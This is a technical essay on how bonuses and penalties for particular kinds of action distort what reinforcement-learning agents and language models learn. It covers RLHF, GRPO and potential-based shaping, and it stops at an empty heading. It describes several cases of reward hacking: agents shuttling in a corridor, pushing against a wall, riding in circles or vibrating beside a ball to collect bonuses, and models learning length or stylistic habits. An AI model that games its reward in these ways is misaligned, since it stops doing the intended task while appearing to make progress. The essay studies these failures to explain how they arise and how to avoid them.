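# Rewards on types of action and the unintended behaviour they produce

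## Rewarding what an agent does and rewarding what it achieves

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. The designer usually cares about a result, such as a won game, a correct answer or a robot reaching the far side of a room, but the scoring rule often also rewards or penalises particular kinds of action. A robot may lose points for jerky movement, and a language model may gain points for calling a calculator or lose them for writing at length.

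An *action-type reward* is a bonus or penalty that an agent receives whenever it takes a certain kind of action, whatever follows from it. An *outcome reward* depends only on the result. Action-type rewards are common and often useful, but they can also teach an agent unintended habits, and developers do not always know that their training includes such a reward.

### States, actions and returns

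*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the standard setup as a loop. An agent (the program in training) observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its *policy*, which is usually a neural network.

Murphy's example has five squares in a column. The top and bottom squares end the episode, and from the three squares between them the agent can move up or down. Entering the bottom square earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

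The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ at 0.99, a goal worth 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. In the column of squares, if γ is 0.9 and the agent starts in the middle, moving down twice is worth 0.9. Moving up first and then coming back down is worth 0.729, because the agent reaches the goal two steps later. With γ at 1, both routes are worth 1, so the agent gains nothing by taking the shorter one.

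Under this reward, moving down is valuable only because it leads to the prize. If the designer put the prize in the top square instead, the same training would produce an agent that goes up. A bonus for the action "move down", however, would still reward moving down after the prize had moved.

Training algorithms mostly use an action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would get on average from the same state. Suppose a half-trained policy tosses a coin to choose between up and down in the middle square and moves down everywhere else. Its average return from the middle is 0.756. Moving down from there returns 0.900, so it has an advantage of 0.144, and moving up has an advantage of −0.144. Policy-gradient methods, which dominate the training of language models, raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the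 others.

In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace policy optimization methods from the oldest to the current ones and find that they all share the same objective, the expected total reward of a trajectory (one complete run of states, actions and rewards). Because only the total is used, a point for a favoured kind of action counts as much as a point for reaching the goal, and the two can't be told apart in the total.

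### Rewards for language models

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a reinforcement learning problem in which the state is the question plus the text so far and each action is the next token. The kinds of action that people care about, such as calling a tool, refusing a request or writing at length, are patterns spread over many tokens, so it is easy to reward them without noticing.

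For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and return 1 or 0. No such checker exists for a good summary or a good poem. Developers then turn to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a network that gives any response a score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

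$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The judgements can come from people or from another AI model. In either case, the data record which response won but not why. If the winners tend to be both more accurate and longer, the reward model may learn to reward length too.

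The language model then trains against these scores, usually with a brake. The *KL penalty* (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\text{objective} = \text{average score} - \beta \times \text{KL}(\text{policy}, \text{reference})$$

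A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Liu and colleagues say this is needed because the reward model learned from the reference policy's responses and may score text unlike them inaccurately. A rule that checks the final answer does not have that weakness, so they drop the penalty when they train on mathematics. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the developers of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models also left out the penalty.

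*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) estimates advantages by comparing several answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, often about eight, and the algorithm scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer then receives that answer's advantage. Comparing answers within a group avoids the need to train a second network to estimate how good each state is.

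### Splitting the reward in two

With these parts in place, the total reward for one run can be written as an outcome term plus a sum of bonuses:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{outcome}} + \sum_t b(\text{type}(a_t))$$

The first term depends only on the result. In the second, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, "type" sorts it into a category such as "tool call" or "move left", and $b$ assigns each category a fixed number, which is positive for a bonus, negative for a penalty, and zero for most categories. The sum runs over the whole episode, so an agent that makes five tool calls collects the bonus five times. Because $b$ doesn't depend on the state or the result, a call that turns a wrong answer into a right one gets the same bonus as a useless call.

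*MAGE* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, uses a reward of nearly this shape. The agent receives 10 points for success, −10 for failure, and 0 if an episode ends in neither. It loses 0.5 points for an invalid action. A length penalty starts once a response passes half the permitted maximum and rises to 1 point at the maximum. The relative sizes of these values matter more than the values. Success is worth 20 points more than failure, so an invalid action still increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success rather than failure by more than 2.5 percentage points. If success and failure were worth 1 and −1, the action would have to raise that chance by more than 25 percentage points.

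Other designs make the bonus depend on the situation. *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small language models to reason with a calculator, gives 1 for a correct answer and scores calculator use separately. When the reference solution needs the calculator, the model earns 0.2 for making at least one call, 0.2 for calls that come with a returned result and 0.6 for agreeing with what the calculator computes. When the reference solution doesn't need it, the model starts with full tool credit and loses 0.2 if it makes a call. This separates useful calls from unnecessary ones much better than a flat bonus does, but someone must work out beforehand which questions need a calculator.

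A *process reward model* scores the intermediate steps of a solution by whether each one is sound, whereas $b$ depends only on the type of step.

Designers add rewards for actions because an agent rewarded only for the final outcome may almost never reach it, which leaves little to learn from. Murphy illustrates the risk with a soccer agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Potential-based shaping, one family of bonuses, avoids this by basing the bonus on changes in a score assigned to each state.

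### Where a bonus on actions comes from

Some training methods reward types of action by design. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a method for training models on tasks that take several tool calls. The method rewards the model for calling tools whose names appear in the reference solution and penalizes it for calls beyond a set limit.

A reward can also favour a type of action because of the judgements it is based on. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the spread of goblin metaphors in the company's models to a reward for a playful personality, which tended to score answers with creature words above answers without them. It reports that the habit "crept in subtly", without a collapse in any evaluation that would have revealed it.

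The training algorithm can produce a preference even when the reward depends only on outcomes. Liu and colleagues used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and showed that GRPO still favours longer wrong answers over shorter ones. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short one. The reward contains no $b$. The preference comes from how the algorithm weights its updates, so it can't be found by reading the reward function alone.

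An action-type reward of any origin is *hidden* when the measures that developers watch do not track the action. For example, accuracy counts correct answers, so a model that starts calling a tool on every question, needed or not, can keep the same accuracy. The total reward may even rise as the bonuses accumulate, which looks like improvement on a chart of training progress.

### A tool worth five points

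Suppose an agent answers questions and can call a search tool first. It is right 90% of the time with the tool and 85% without it. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so calling the tool is worth 0.90 on average and not calling it is worth 0.85. The *action gap* is how much more the best action is worth than the alternative under the intended reward, which here is 0.05.

With a penalty of 0.02 per call, calling is still worth 0.88 and the best policy still calls. With any penalty above 0.05, the best policy never calls; at 0.06, for example, calling is worth only 0.84. The designer may have wanted only to discourage waste, but has lost five correct answers in every hundred. On a test of 200 questions, a fall from 90% to 85% is within ordinary sampling noise.

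Whether the penalty does harm depends on how well the agent can recognise the questions that need the tool. Suppose that on one question in ten the tool raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 90%, and that on the other nine the chance is 90% either way. Overall accuracy is again 90% with the tool and 85% without. If the agent can tell which questions are which, a penalty of 0.06 now does what the designer hoped. The agent stops calling the tool on the nine questions and keeps calling it on the tenth, where the gain of 0.5 exceeds the penalty. Accuracy stays at 90% with a tenth of the calls.

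A bonus has no such safe range. On the nine questions where calling gains nothing, the action gap is zero, so any bonus, however small, makes calling the better choice. If the bonus is 0.1 and the agent goes from calling on a fifth of those questions to calling on all of them, its average reward on them rises from 0.92 to 1.00 while its accuracy stays the same.

The KL penalty makes this sharp switch gradual. Murphy derives the best policy, which multiplies the reference policy's probability for each choice by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. The agent in the earlier example gains 0.05 from the tool on every question. If its reference policy calls the tool half the time and β is 0.05, the best policy calls it 73% of the time with no charge, 50% at a charge of 0.05, and 27% at a charge of 0.10. A smaller β makes the change more abrupt, and without the penalty the sharp switch returns.

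GRPO can change the threshold itself. For example, a group might contain eight answers, four with a call and four without, with a charge of only 0.01 per call subtracted from the reward before the algorithm compares the answers. In about 34% of such groups all eight answers are correct, so the charge is the only difference between their rewards. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns this difference into an advantage of −1 for every answer with a call and +1 for every answer without. A charge of 0.0001 would give the same figures. Averaged over all groups, these cases raise the advantage of answers without a call by roughly 0.7 relative to answers with one. The tool's better accuracy, which shows only in groups with some wrong answers, offsets this by only roughly 0.1. Training therefore pushes the agent away from the tool at a fifth of the break-even charge. Liu and colleagues object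 to the same division for a related reason: it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out.

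## When a bonus on an action changes the best policy

The tool-using agent made one choice per question, so comparing the charge with the action gap was enough to predict its best policy. An agent that acts many times can earn the same bonus repeatedly, and may change its whole route to do so. Some bonuses cancel out over a route and leave the best policy unchanged, but most do not.

### From one decision to many

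Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return that an agent can expect, under the intended reward, if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and makes the best choices from then on. The action gap of $a$ is then

$$\Delta(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a') - Q^*(s,a)$$

If the episode ends after this action, a bonus $b$ on $a$ alone makes $a$ the only best choice exactly when $b$ exceeds $\Delta(s,a)$, as with the search tool. If every action earns the same bonus in this case, the best choice doesn't change.

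In a longer episode the number of bonuses matters as well as their size. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy $\pi$ under the intended reward. Let $N(\pi)$ be the average number of times that the policy takes the favoured action, with later times discounted like any other reward. If each one earns a bonus $c$, the policy's total is $J(\pi) + cN(\pi)$. A policy $\pi'$ with worse results but more bonuses overtakes the intended best policy $\pi$ when

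$$c > \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi')}{N(\pi') - N(\pi)}$$

The top of the fraction is the value of the results the agent gives up, and the bottom is the number of extra bonuses it collects by doing so. If an agent can gain ten extra bonuses by giving up a result worth 0.2, it does better to take them when each bonus is worth more than 0.02. In a single decision the bottom is 1, so the fraction equals the action gap. If the agent can repeat the favoured action forever, the bottom can grow large, and even a bonus that seems negligible compared with the prize can change the best policy.

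### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions to a reward are safe in every environment. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as a score for how close the state is to the goal. When the agent takes action $a$ and moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra

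$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. If $\Phi$ is bounded and the task never ends, the extra reward does not change which policies are best, whatever numbers the designer chooses. Tasks that end need extra care.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a route of $T$ steps, from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

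The sum adds the potential of each state between the two ends when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Both terms carry the same discount, so they cancel. If the route never ends and γ is below 1, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

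The name comes from physics. The energy needed to carry a weight between two points on a hillside depends only on their heights, not on the path, so a weight carried back to its starting point gains no energy overall.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives another proof, which works state by state. The shaped reward changes the value of an action from $Q^*(s,a)$ to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The values of all actions available in a state shift by the same amount, so the gaps between them do not change. The same shift applies to the values of any fixed policy, so a nearly best policy stays nearly best, and the advantages used in training stay the same.

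Such a term can still help the agent learn. Murphy cites a proof that, for an agent that stores a separate value for each state, adding the shaping term is equivalent to starting those values at $\Phi$. The potential acts as an initial guess that experience can correct. The ideal guess is the true value of each state. Ng and colleagues approximated these values in a grid world where the agent lost 1 point per move and went in the intended direction 80% of the time. They set the potential to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of moves remaining. A poor guess may slow training, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

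### Why other bonuses are not safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. If an added term does not have this form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a version of the argument that is easy to follow. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment.)

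In an environment whose intended reward is always zero, every policy is equally good. If the added term $F$ is harmless, every policy must still be equally good when $F$ is the only reward.

Suppose two actions can both take the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $F$ gives a larger reward for one of them. In an environment where both actions always lead to $s'$, they have identical consequences, yet only the one with the larger reward is now worth taking. A harmless term therefore can't give different rewards for two actions that take the agent from the same starting state to the same next state. A flat bonus on tool calls breaks this rule whenever an agent could reach the same state with or without the call.

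The remaining step concerns whole routes. Suppose two endless routes from the same state earn different totals under $F$. Choose an environment that lets the agent pick either one, and one of them is strictly better. So if $F$ is harmless, all routes from a state $s$ must earn the same total, which we can write as $-\Phi(s)$. A route's total is the reward for its opening step plus γ times the total from the next state:

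$$-\Phi(s) = F(s,a,s') - \gamma\Phi(s')$$

Rearranging gives $F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the formula above. An intended reward of zero everywhere is an extreme case, but the result is the same whenever differences in $F$ outweigh differences in the intended reward.

In this argument, we can choose any environment, but a real designer usually knows something about theirs. The original proof even allowed any state to lead directly to any other. Jenner and colleagues considered designers who know that some moves are impossible. For example, a designer may know that a robot moves one square at a time on a grid, but not where the walls are or how often the wheels slip. Potentials are still the only harmless additions, as long as wherever a state could lead to two different states, different actions could lead to each. Most grids meet this condition, so knowing which moves are possible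 does not make bonuses on actions safe.

The same paper suggests checking whether a bonus comes from a potential by comparing pairs of two-step routes that share a start square and a finish square. On a grid, "right then left" and "up then down" both return the agent to its starting square. A bonus $c$ on moves to the right adds $c$ to the total reward for the first route and nothing to the second, so this bonus does not come from a potential.

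A designer who knows the environment exactly can change the reward in more ways without changing the best policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task, including some that a potential could not produce. For instance, a designer can lower the reward for one possible outcome of an action and raise it for another, as long as the action's average reward stays the same, because the agent cannot choose between those outcomes. A flat bonus too small to pass the threshold for any rival policy is also harmless in that task, but it may not be if the task changes.

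### Steps to the right and steps to the left

Suppose a corridor of squares has a goal at the right end and there is no discounting. The agent earns $c$ for each step right and loses $c$ for each step left. From three squares away, the direct route earns $3c$. An agent that first wanders two squares back loses $2c$ and then earns $5c$, for the same total of $3c$. Every route from that square to the goal earns the same total, so the bonus doesn't change which route is best.

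This bonus rewards types of action, but it also comes from a potential, $c$ times the agent's position, because a given action always changes the position by the same amount.

A payment of $c$ for each attempt to move right can be harmless even if the agent slips. Suppose an attempt to move in either direction goes the wrong way 20% of the time, so an attempt to move right gains 0.6 squares on average. Away from any walls, the payment then equals the average gain in a potential that rises by $c/0.6$ per square, so it is still harmless by the averaging rule of Skalse and colleagues. But the same payment is harmful if the floor has an icy patch where attempts go the wrong way half the time, because an agent that keeps trying to move right on the ice earns $c$ per attempt and gets nowhere on average.

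A more common problem is a task that can end in more than one way. Place the agent in the middle of a corridor with an exit three steps to the left, worth 1.0, and another exit three steps to the right, worth 0.8. Without the bonus, the agent should go left. With it, the two totals are

$$\text{left: } 1.0 - 3c \qquad\qquad \text{right: } 0.8 + 3c$$

Going right is better when $6c$ exceeds 0.2, or when $c$ exceeds about 0.033. At $c = 0.05$, the left exit is worth 0.85 to the agent and the right exit 0.95. A bonus one-twentieth the size of the larger prize is therefore enough to make the best policy always take the exit with the smaller prize.

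The bonus still comes from a potential, and the apparent conflict with the theorem is due to the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which vanishes if the agent goes on for ever but remains when an episode ends. Without discounting, this term is the same for every route to a single goal, but with two exits it is $3c$ at the right exit and $-3c$ at the left one, with positions measured from the start.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a starker example. One final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With the shaping term, entering the first is worth $100 + 10\gamma$ and entering the second is worth $1000\gamma$. The agent prefers the second state whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.10, which covers practically every value designers use.

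His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Without discounting it is enough for the final states to share the same potential, since the leftover term is then the same for all of them. With discounting they need to be zero. A shared potential of 5, say, would be worth less to an agent that arrived later, and so would reward finishing early. (A constant charge per step, likewise, affects how long an agent takes.)

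In the corridor with two exits, the designer can keep the potential at $c$ times the position everywhere except the exits, where it is set to zero. An agent that goes right gains $c$ on each of its first two steps and loses $2c$ on the step through the exit. An agent that goes left loses $c$ on each of its first two steps and gains $2c$ on the last. Both totals are zero, so the agent chooses between 1.0 and 0.8 as intended. But the reward is no longer a flat bonus on steps to the right, because the last such step now brings a penalty.

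Grześ had earlier proposed a simpler fix, giving no shaping reward on the final step. He now shows that this fails because the squares just before the exits still have different potentials. In this corridor, the agent would keep $2c$ on the way to the right exit and lose $2c$ on the way to the left one. Its choice would flip at $c = 0.05$ instead of 0.033.

Time limits raise the same problem. Training often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, and Grześ points out that the state where it stops then counts as a final state. If time runs out when the agent is far to the right, the agent keeps the bonus for all the ground it gained unless the last reward subtracts it.

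Discounting also breaks the symmetry of the original scheme. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the agent moves back and forth between two squares forever. Its bonuses and penalties add up to about $0.51c$ if its first step is right, but about $-0.51c$ if it starts from the same square and steps left first. If the rewards came from a potential, every endless route from a given state would earn the same total. To match $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the bonuses and penalties would have to vary with position.

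### Rewarding one direction only

Many designers add a bonus for progress and no penalty for going back. Suppose the agent earns $c$ for each step right and nothing for each step left, γ is 0.95, and a goal worth 1 lies at the right-hand end. From the square next to the goal, stepping in earns $1 + c$. The agent could instead step left, step right, and repeat this for ever:

$$c\left(\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots\right) = \frac{\gamma c}{1 - \gamma^2} \approx 9.74c$$

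Shuttling is better when $9.74c$ exceeds $1 + c$, which happens when $c$ is above about 0.114. In terms of the earlier formula, the agent gives up a result worth 1 and gains 8.74 extra bonuses. With $c$ at 0.12, entering the goal is worth 1.12 and shuttling is worth 1.17.

An agent that starts further away will walk right until it reaches the last square before the goal, then move back and forth there. A designer who tracked only its distance from the goal would wrongly think it was making excellent progress.

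The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor γ. It is about 0.27 when γ is 0.9 and about 0.02 when γ is 0.99, because a higher γ gives future bonuses more weight. With no discounting, any positive bonus is enough. Klassen gives an example where each step loses 1 point, each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, and the goal is worth 100. A step forward and a step back together earn 1 point, so an agent that goes back and forth long enough can earn more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 points for each step back makes the same loop lose 2 points.

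Walls make it easier still to collect the bonus. Put a wall at the right-hand end of the corridor and the goal at the left-hand end, and pay $c$ whenever the agent chooses "right", whether or not it moves. An agent next to the goal can step in and earn 1. Or it can walk to the wall and push against it for ever, which earns

$$c\left(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} = 20c$$

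Pushing against the wall is better once $c$ exceeds 0.05, less than half the threshold for shuttling, because the agent doesn't have to use every other step to go back. If the agent starts ten steps from the goal, the delay cuts the value of the prize to 0.63 and the threshold falls to about 0.032.

The symmetric scheme also fails when there is a wall, even without discounting. Each push against the wall earns $c$ without changing the agent's position, and no later step left cancels that bonus, so any positive $c$ makes endless pushing the best policy. Rewarding the change in position instead of the chosen action removes this problem, since an agent that stays where it is earns no bonus.

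### The bicycle and the ball

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into the one-directional problem in a harder task. Their agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle while driving it to a goal. In early experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They observed that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

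Suppose the reward is proportional to the distance gained towards the goal, with no penalty for moving away. If the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 50 metres and the goal lies outside the circle, each lap takes it 100 metres closer to the goal and then 100 metres further away. The agent is rewarded for 100 metres of progress per lap, even though it ends each lap where it began. An equal penalty for moving away would reduce the total reward for a full lap to zero, apart from the effect of discounting. A bicycle is also very stable on a circle of the right size, so an agent that is still learning to balance can easily discover how to ride in circles.

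The soccer agent with a reward for touching the ball has the same problem. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites Ng and colleagues for a robot that learned, under this reward, to stand beside the ball and vibrate rapidly, because each renewed contact earned another reward. This account is brief and second-hand, and the same paper changes a detail of the bicycle story by describing the circles as small. But Ng and colleagues do trace well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that do not come from a potential, and a bonus for each touch is such a reward.

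A potential can encourage contact with the ball without this flaw. Give every state in which the robot is touching the ball a potential of $k$, and every other state a potential of zero. Making contact then gives a reward of $\gamma k$, and breaking contact gives a penalty of $k$. If the robot lets go on the next step, the discounted penalty is $\gamma k$, so the touch and release add up to zero. If it never lets go, it receives a penalty of $(1-\gamma)k$ at every later step, and the discounted sum of these penalties also cancels the initial reward. The robot gets an early signal that contact may be useful, but contact alone doesn't increase its total discounted reward.

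### When one response is the whole episode

In the usual form of RLHF, the language model receives a prompt, writes one response, and gets one score. The prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, after which the episode ends. Because a final state must have a potential of zero, the shaping term for a prompt $x$ is

$$\gamma \times 0 - \Phi(x) = -\Phi(x)$$

This amount depends only on the prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that potential-based shaping in this setting is exactly a shift in reward that is the same for every response to a given prompt. For example, a designer could add 10 points to every response to a chemistry question, and the best response to each question would stay the same.

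Treating each token as a separate action does not give the designer more options. The designer could assign a potential to every unfinished text and reward each token by the change in potential it produces. Without discounting, these rewards telescope as they do in the corridor, and their sum over the whole response is again $-\Phi(x)$.

A bonus on a feature of the response, such as a bulleted list or a confident tone, is different, because some responses to a prompt have the feature and others do not. Without a KL penalty, the action gap still decides whether such a bonus changes the best response. With one, there is no safe size. Lamparth and colleagues use the same formula for the best policy as in the tool example:

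$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $y$ is a response, $R$ is its score, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. A shift in score that depends only on the prompt multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 cancels that factor. A bonus $b$ on a feature multiplies only the weights of responses with that feature, by $e^{b/\beta}$. Any nonzero bonus therefore changes the best policy if the reference policy sometimes writes responses with the feature and sometimes without it.

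Suppose a plain answer scores 1.0 and an answer with a bulleted list scores 0.8. The reference policy writes each half the time, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1. The best policy then gives the plain answer 88% of the time. If lists earn a bonus of 0.1, the plain answer still scores higher, but the best policy gives it only 73% of the time. A test that checked only which answer scores higher would find no difference. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can agree on the ranking of every pair of responses and still produce different policies. Doubling every score leaves the best policy unchanged when there is no KL penalty, but here it has the same effect as halving β.

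We cannot detect a reward shift that depends only on the prompt from preference data, because it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model's score difference. It also cancels in GRPO when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. A bonus on a feature does not cancel in either case if the compared responses differ in that feature.

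## Feedback on actions that training mistakes for reward

A dog owner who says "good dog" when the dog turns towards the house is usually telling it that the turn was right, not inviting it to collect as much praise as possible. But a reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent to maximize its total reward. If the agent is praised for each step towards the house and only mildly scolded for each step back, it gets the most reward by walking back and forth forever, like the agent in the corridor that never entered the goal.

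### How people train a virtual dog

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people give feedback as reward for the learner to collect or as advice about what to do. When a learner makes only one choice, such as whether to press a lever, the two kinds of feedback look the same. They differ when the learner can repeat its actions, because a teacher who thinks of feedback as reward should avoid letting the learner earn a net reward by going through the same loop of actions again and again.

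The task took place on a grid of nine squares. A virtual dog started in the bottom left corner and had to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner. The other four squares were a garden it had to stay out of. The correct route took four steps.

In the first experiment, 39 online participants watched 24 dogs take one step each, which covered every possible step on the grid. They rated each step on a slider from −1 (a mild shock) through scolding, no response and praise to +1 (a few treats). They also judged whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing. By their own judgements of what dogs like, 36 of the 39 gave feedback that contained a loop with a net reward. The average participant's feedback added up to +1.20 for one six-step loop along the path and back through the garden. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy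 under each participant's feedback returned to squares it had already visited for 38 of the 39.

Fifteen participants mostly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path square, even backwards, which neither hypothesis had predicted. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people do not design rewards as incentives than that they all use them to mark individual actions as right or wrong.

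Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, half using a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half a purely verbal one. Profitable loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people using the physical scale and 35 of the 40 using the verbal one. The mixture of treats and words on the original slider therefore does not explain the original result.

People reduce their praise once a dog has mastered a skill, but slowly. The researchers had 37 people train a single dog, which was programmed to improve over several days whatever feedback it received. On the eighth and last day, the six-step loop still earned 0.67 on average. In a longer version, the figure fell to 0.19 after seven days of perfect behaviour and was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but participants still gave an average of about 0.43 for correct steps before the final one.

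In the last set of experiments, the dogs actually learned from the feedback. Each of 180 participants trained one of six algorithms for ten rounds. Four of the algorithms maximised reward, and two used the feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher wanted. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as evidence went into the house consistently. The other four kept walking around on the path, where they received more praise. All six could learn the full task, since a simulated teacher succeeded with each of them by rewarding only reaching the house and punishing wrong moves.

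Participants did not adapt when an algorithm exploited their praise. They gave reward-maximising learners about as much praise for the intermediate steps as they gave the other two types of learner. Two further experiments, one without random exploration and one with pictures of children instead of dogs, found the same difference in success.

The participants were online workers teaching cartoon learners on a very small grid, so the percentages may not apply to people who rate the outputs of language models. However, a later paper, *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, is consistent with these findings. It found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something to the learner.

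### Preferences about choices

RLHF usually collects comparisons instead of praise, but comparisons can also express a judgement about actions. The standard method assumes that people comparing two clips of behaviour prefer the one with more reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people instead prefer the clip with better decisions.

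They give an example in which every step has a reward of −1 and both clips last two steps, so each clip has a total reward of −2. The agent makes the best possible moves in one clip, but in the other its moves leave it 4 points worse off than the best moves would have. Under the standard assumption, people would choose between the clips at random, but most people would surely pick the one with the best moves. In earlier work, Knox and colleagues found that a model based on the quality of decisions fitted human preferences better than one based on the reward in each clip.

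If people do judge decisions, fitting a network to their comparisons does not recover the reward. It recovers the *optimal advantage*:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$$

The optimal advantage is the negative of the action gap, so it is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every other action. (The advantage in policy-gradient methods instead compares an action's value with the average under the current policy.) A developer who assumes that the network has learned a reward will train an agent to maximise the sum of these numbers.

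Treating feedback on actions as reward is harmless if the highest score in every state is zero. The best possible total is then also zero, and the agent can reach it only by taking a best action every time, whatever the discount factor. Potential-based shaping produces these scores, on average, when the potential is the true value of each state. They make learning easier, because each reward immediately shows how good the action was, but they also make it unnecessary, since the agent could take the action with the highest score.

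Comparisons between clips of equal length do not fix the zero point of the scores. Adding 0.1 to the score of every action raises both clips' totals equally and leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Suppose the network gives the best actions 0.1 and a step back −0.05. A step forward and a step back then earn 0.05 together, so without discounting an agent can earn more by repeating them forever than by finishing. If every action has a negative score, every loop loses points, and the agent will end the episode even when the task requires it to keep going.

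The dog trainers' feedback has the same flaw. If a correct step earns 1 and a step back earns −0.5, stepping forward and back earns 0.5 each time. Subtracting 1 from all the feedback changes these values to 0 and −1.5, so repeating the two steps no longer increases the total reward.

Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grid tasks, using artificial preferences based on the quality of decisions. They compared agents that maximised the sum of the learned scores with agents that always took the highest-scoring action. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which agent did better from whether the highest-scoring loop had a positive or negative total and whether the task's best policy ended the episode. Because the preferences were artificial, the experiment shows what happens if people judge decisions, but it doesn't measure how often people do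 so.

One partial remedy is to let some clips continue past the end of an episode, with the agent staying in the finished state and receiving zero reward. This gives the network a fixed reference point, and it moved the highest scores closer to zero but not to zero. Subtracting the highest score in each state removed the difference between the two kinds of agent in all 90 tasks. Knox and colleagues still advise against this subtraction because it could change the best policy if the preferences actually reflected total reward.

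The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next response, without counting the turns that follow. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since rewards are meant to accumulate over a conversation. If the score is an optimal advantage, the same training code is correct because the score already accounts for later consequences.

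Adding up the scores over a conversation would bring the problem back. A constant added to every score makes no difference to a single response, but the sum counts it once per turn. If good replies score about 2, a conversation that solves a problem in two turns totals about 4, and one that takes eight turns totals about 16.

### Potentials for actions

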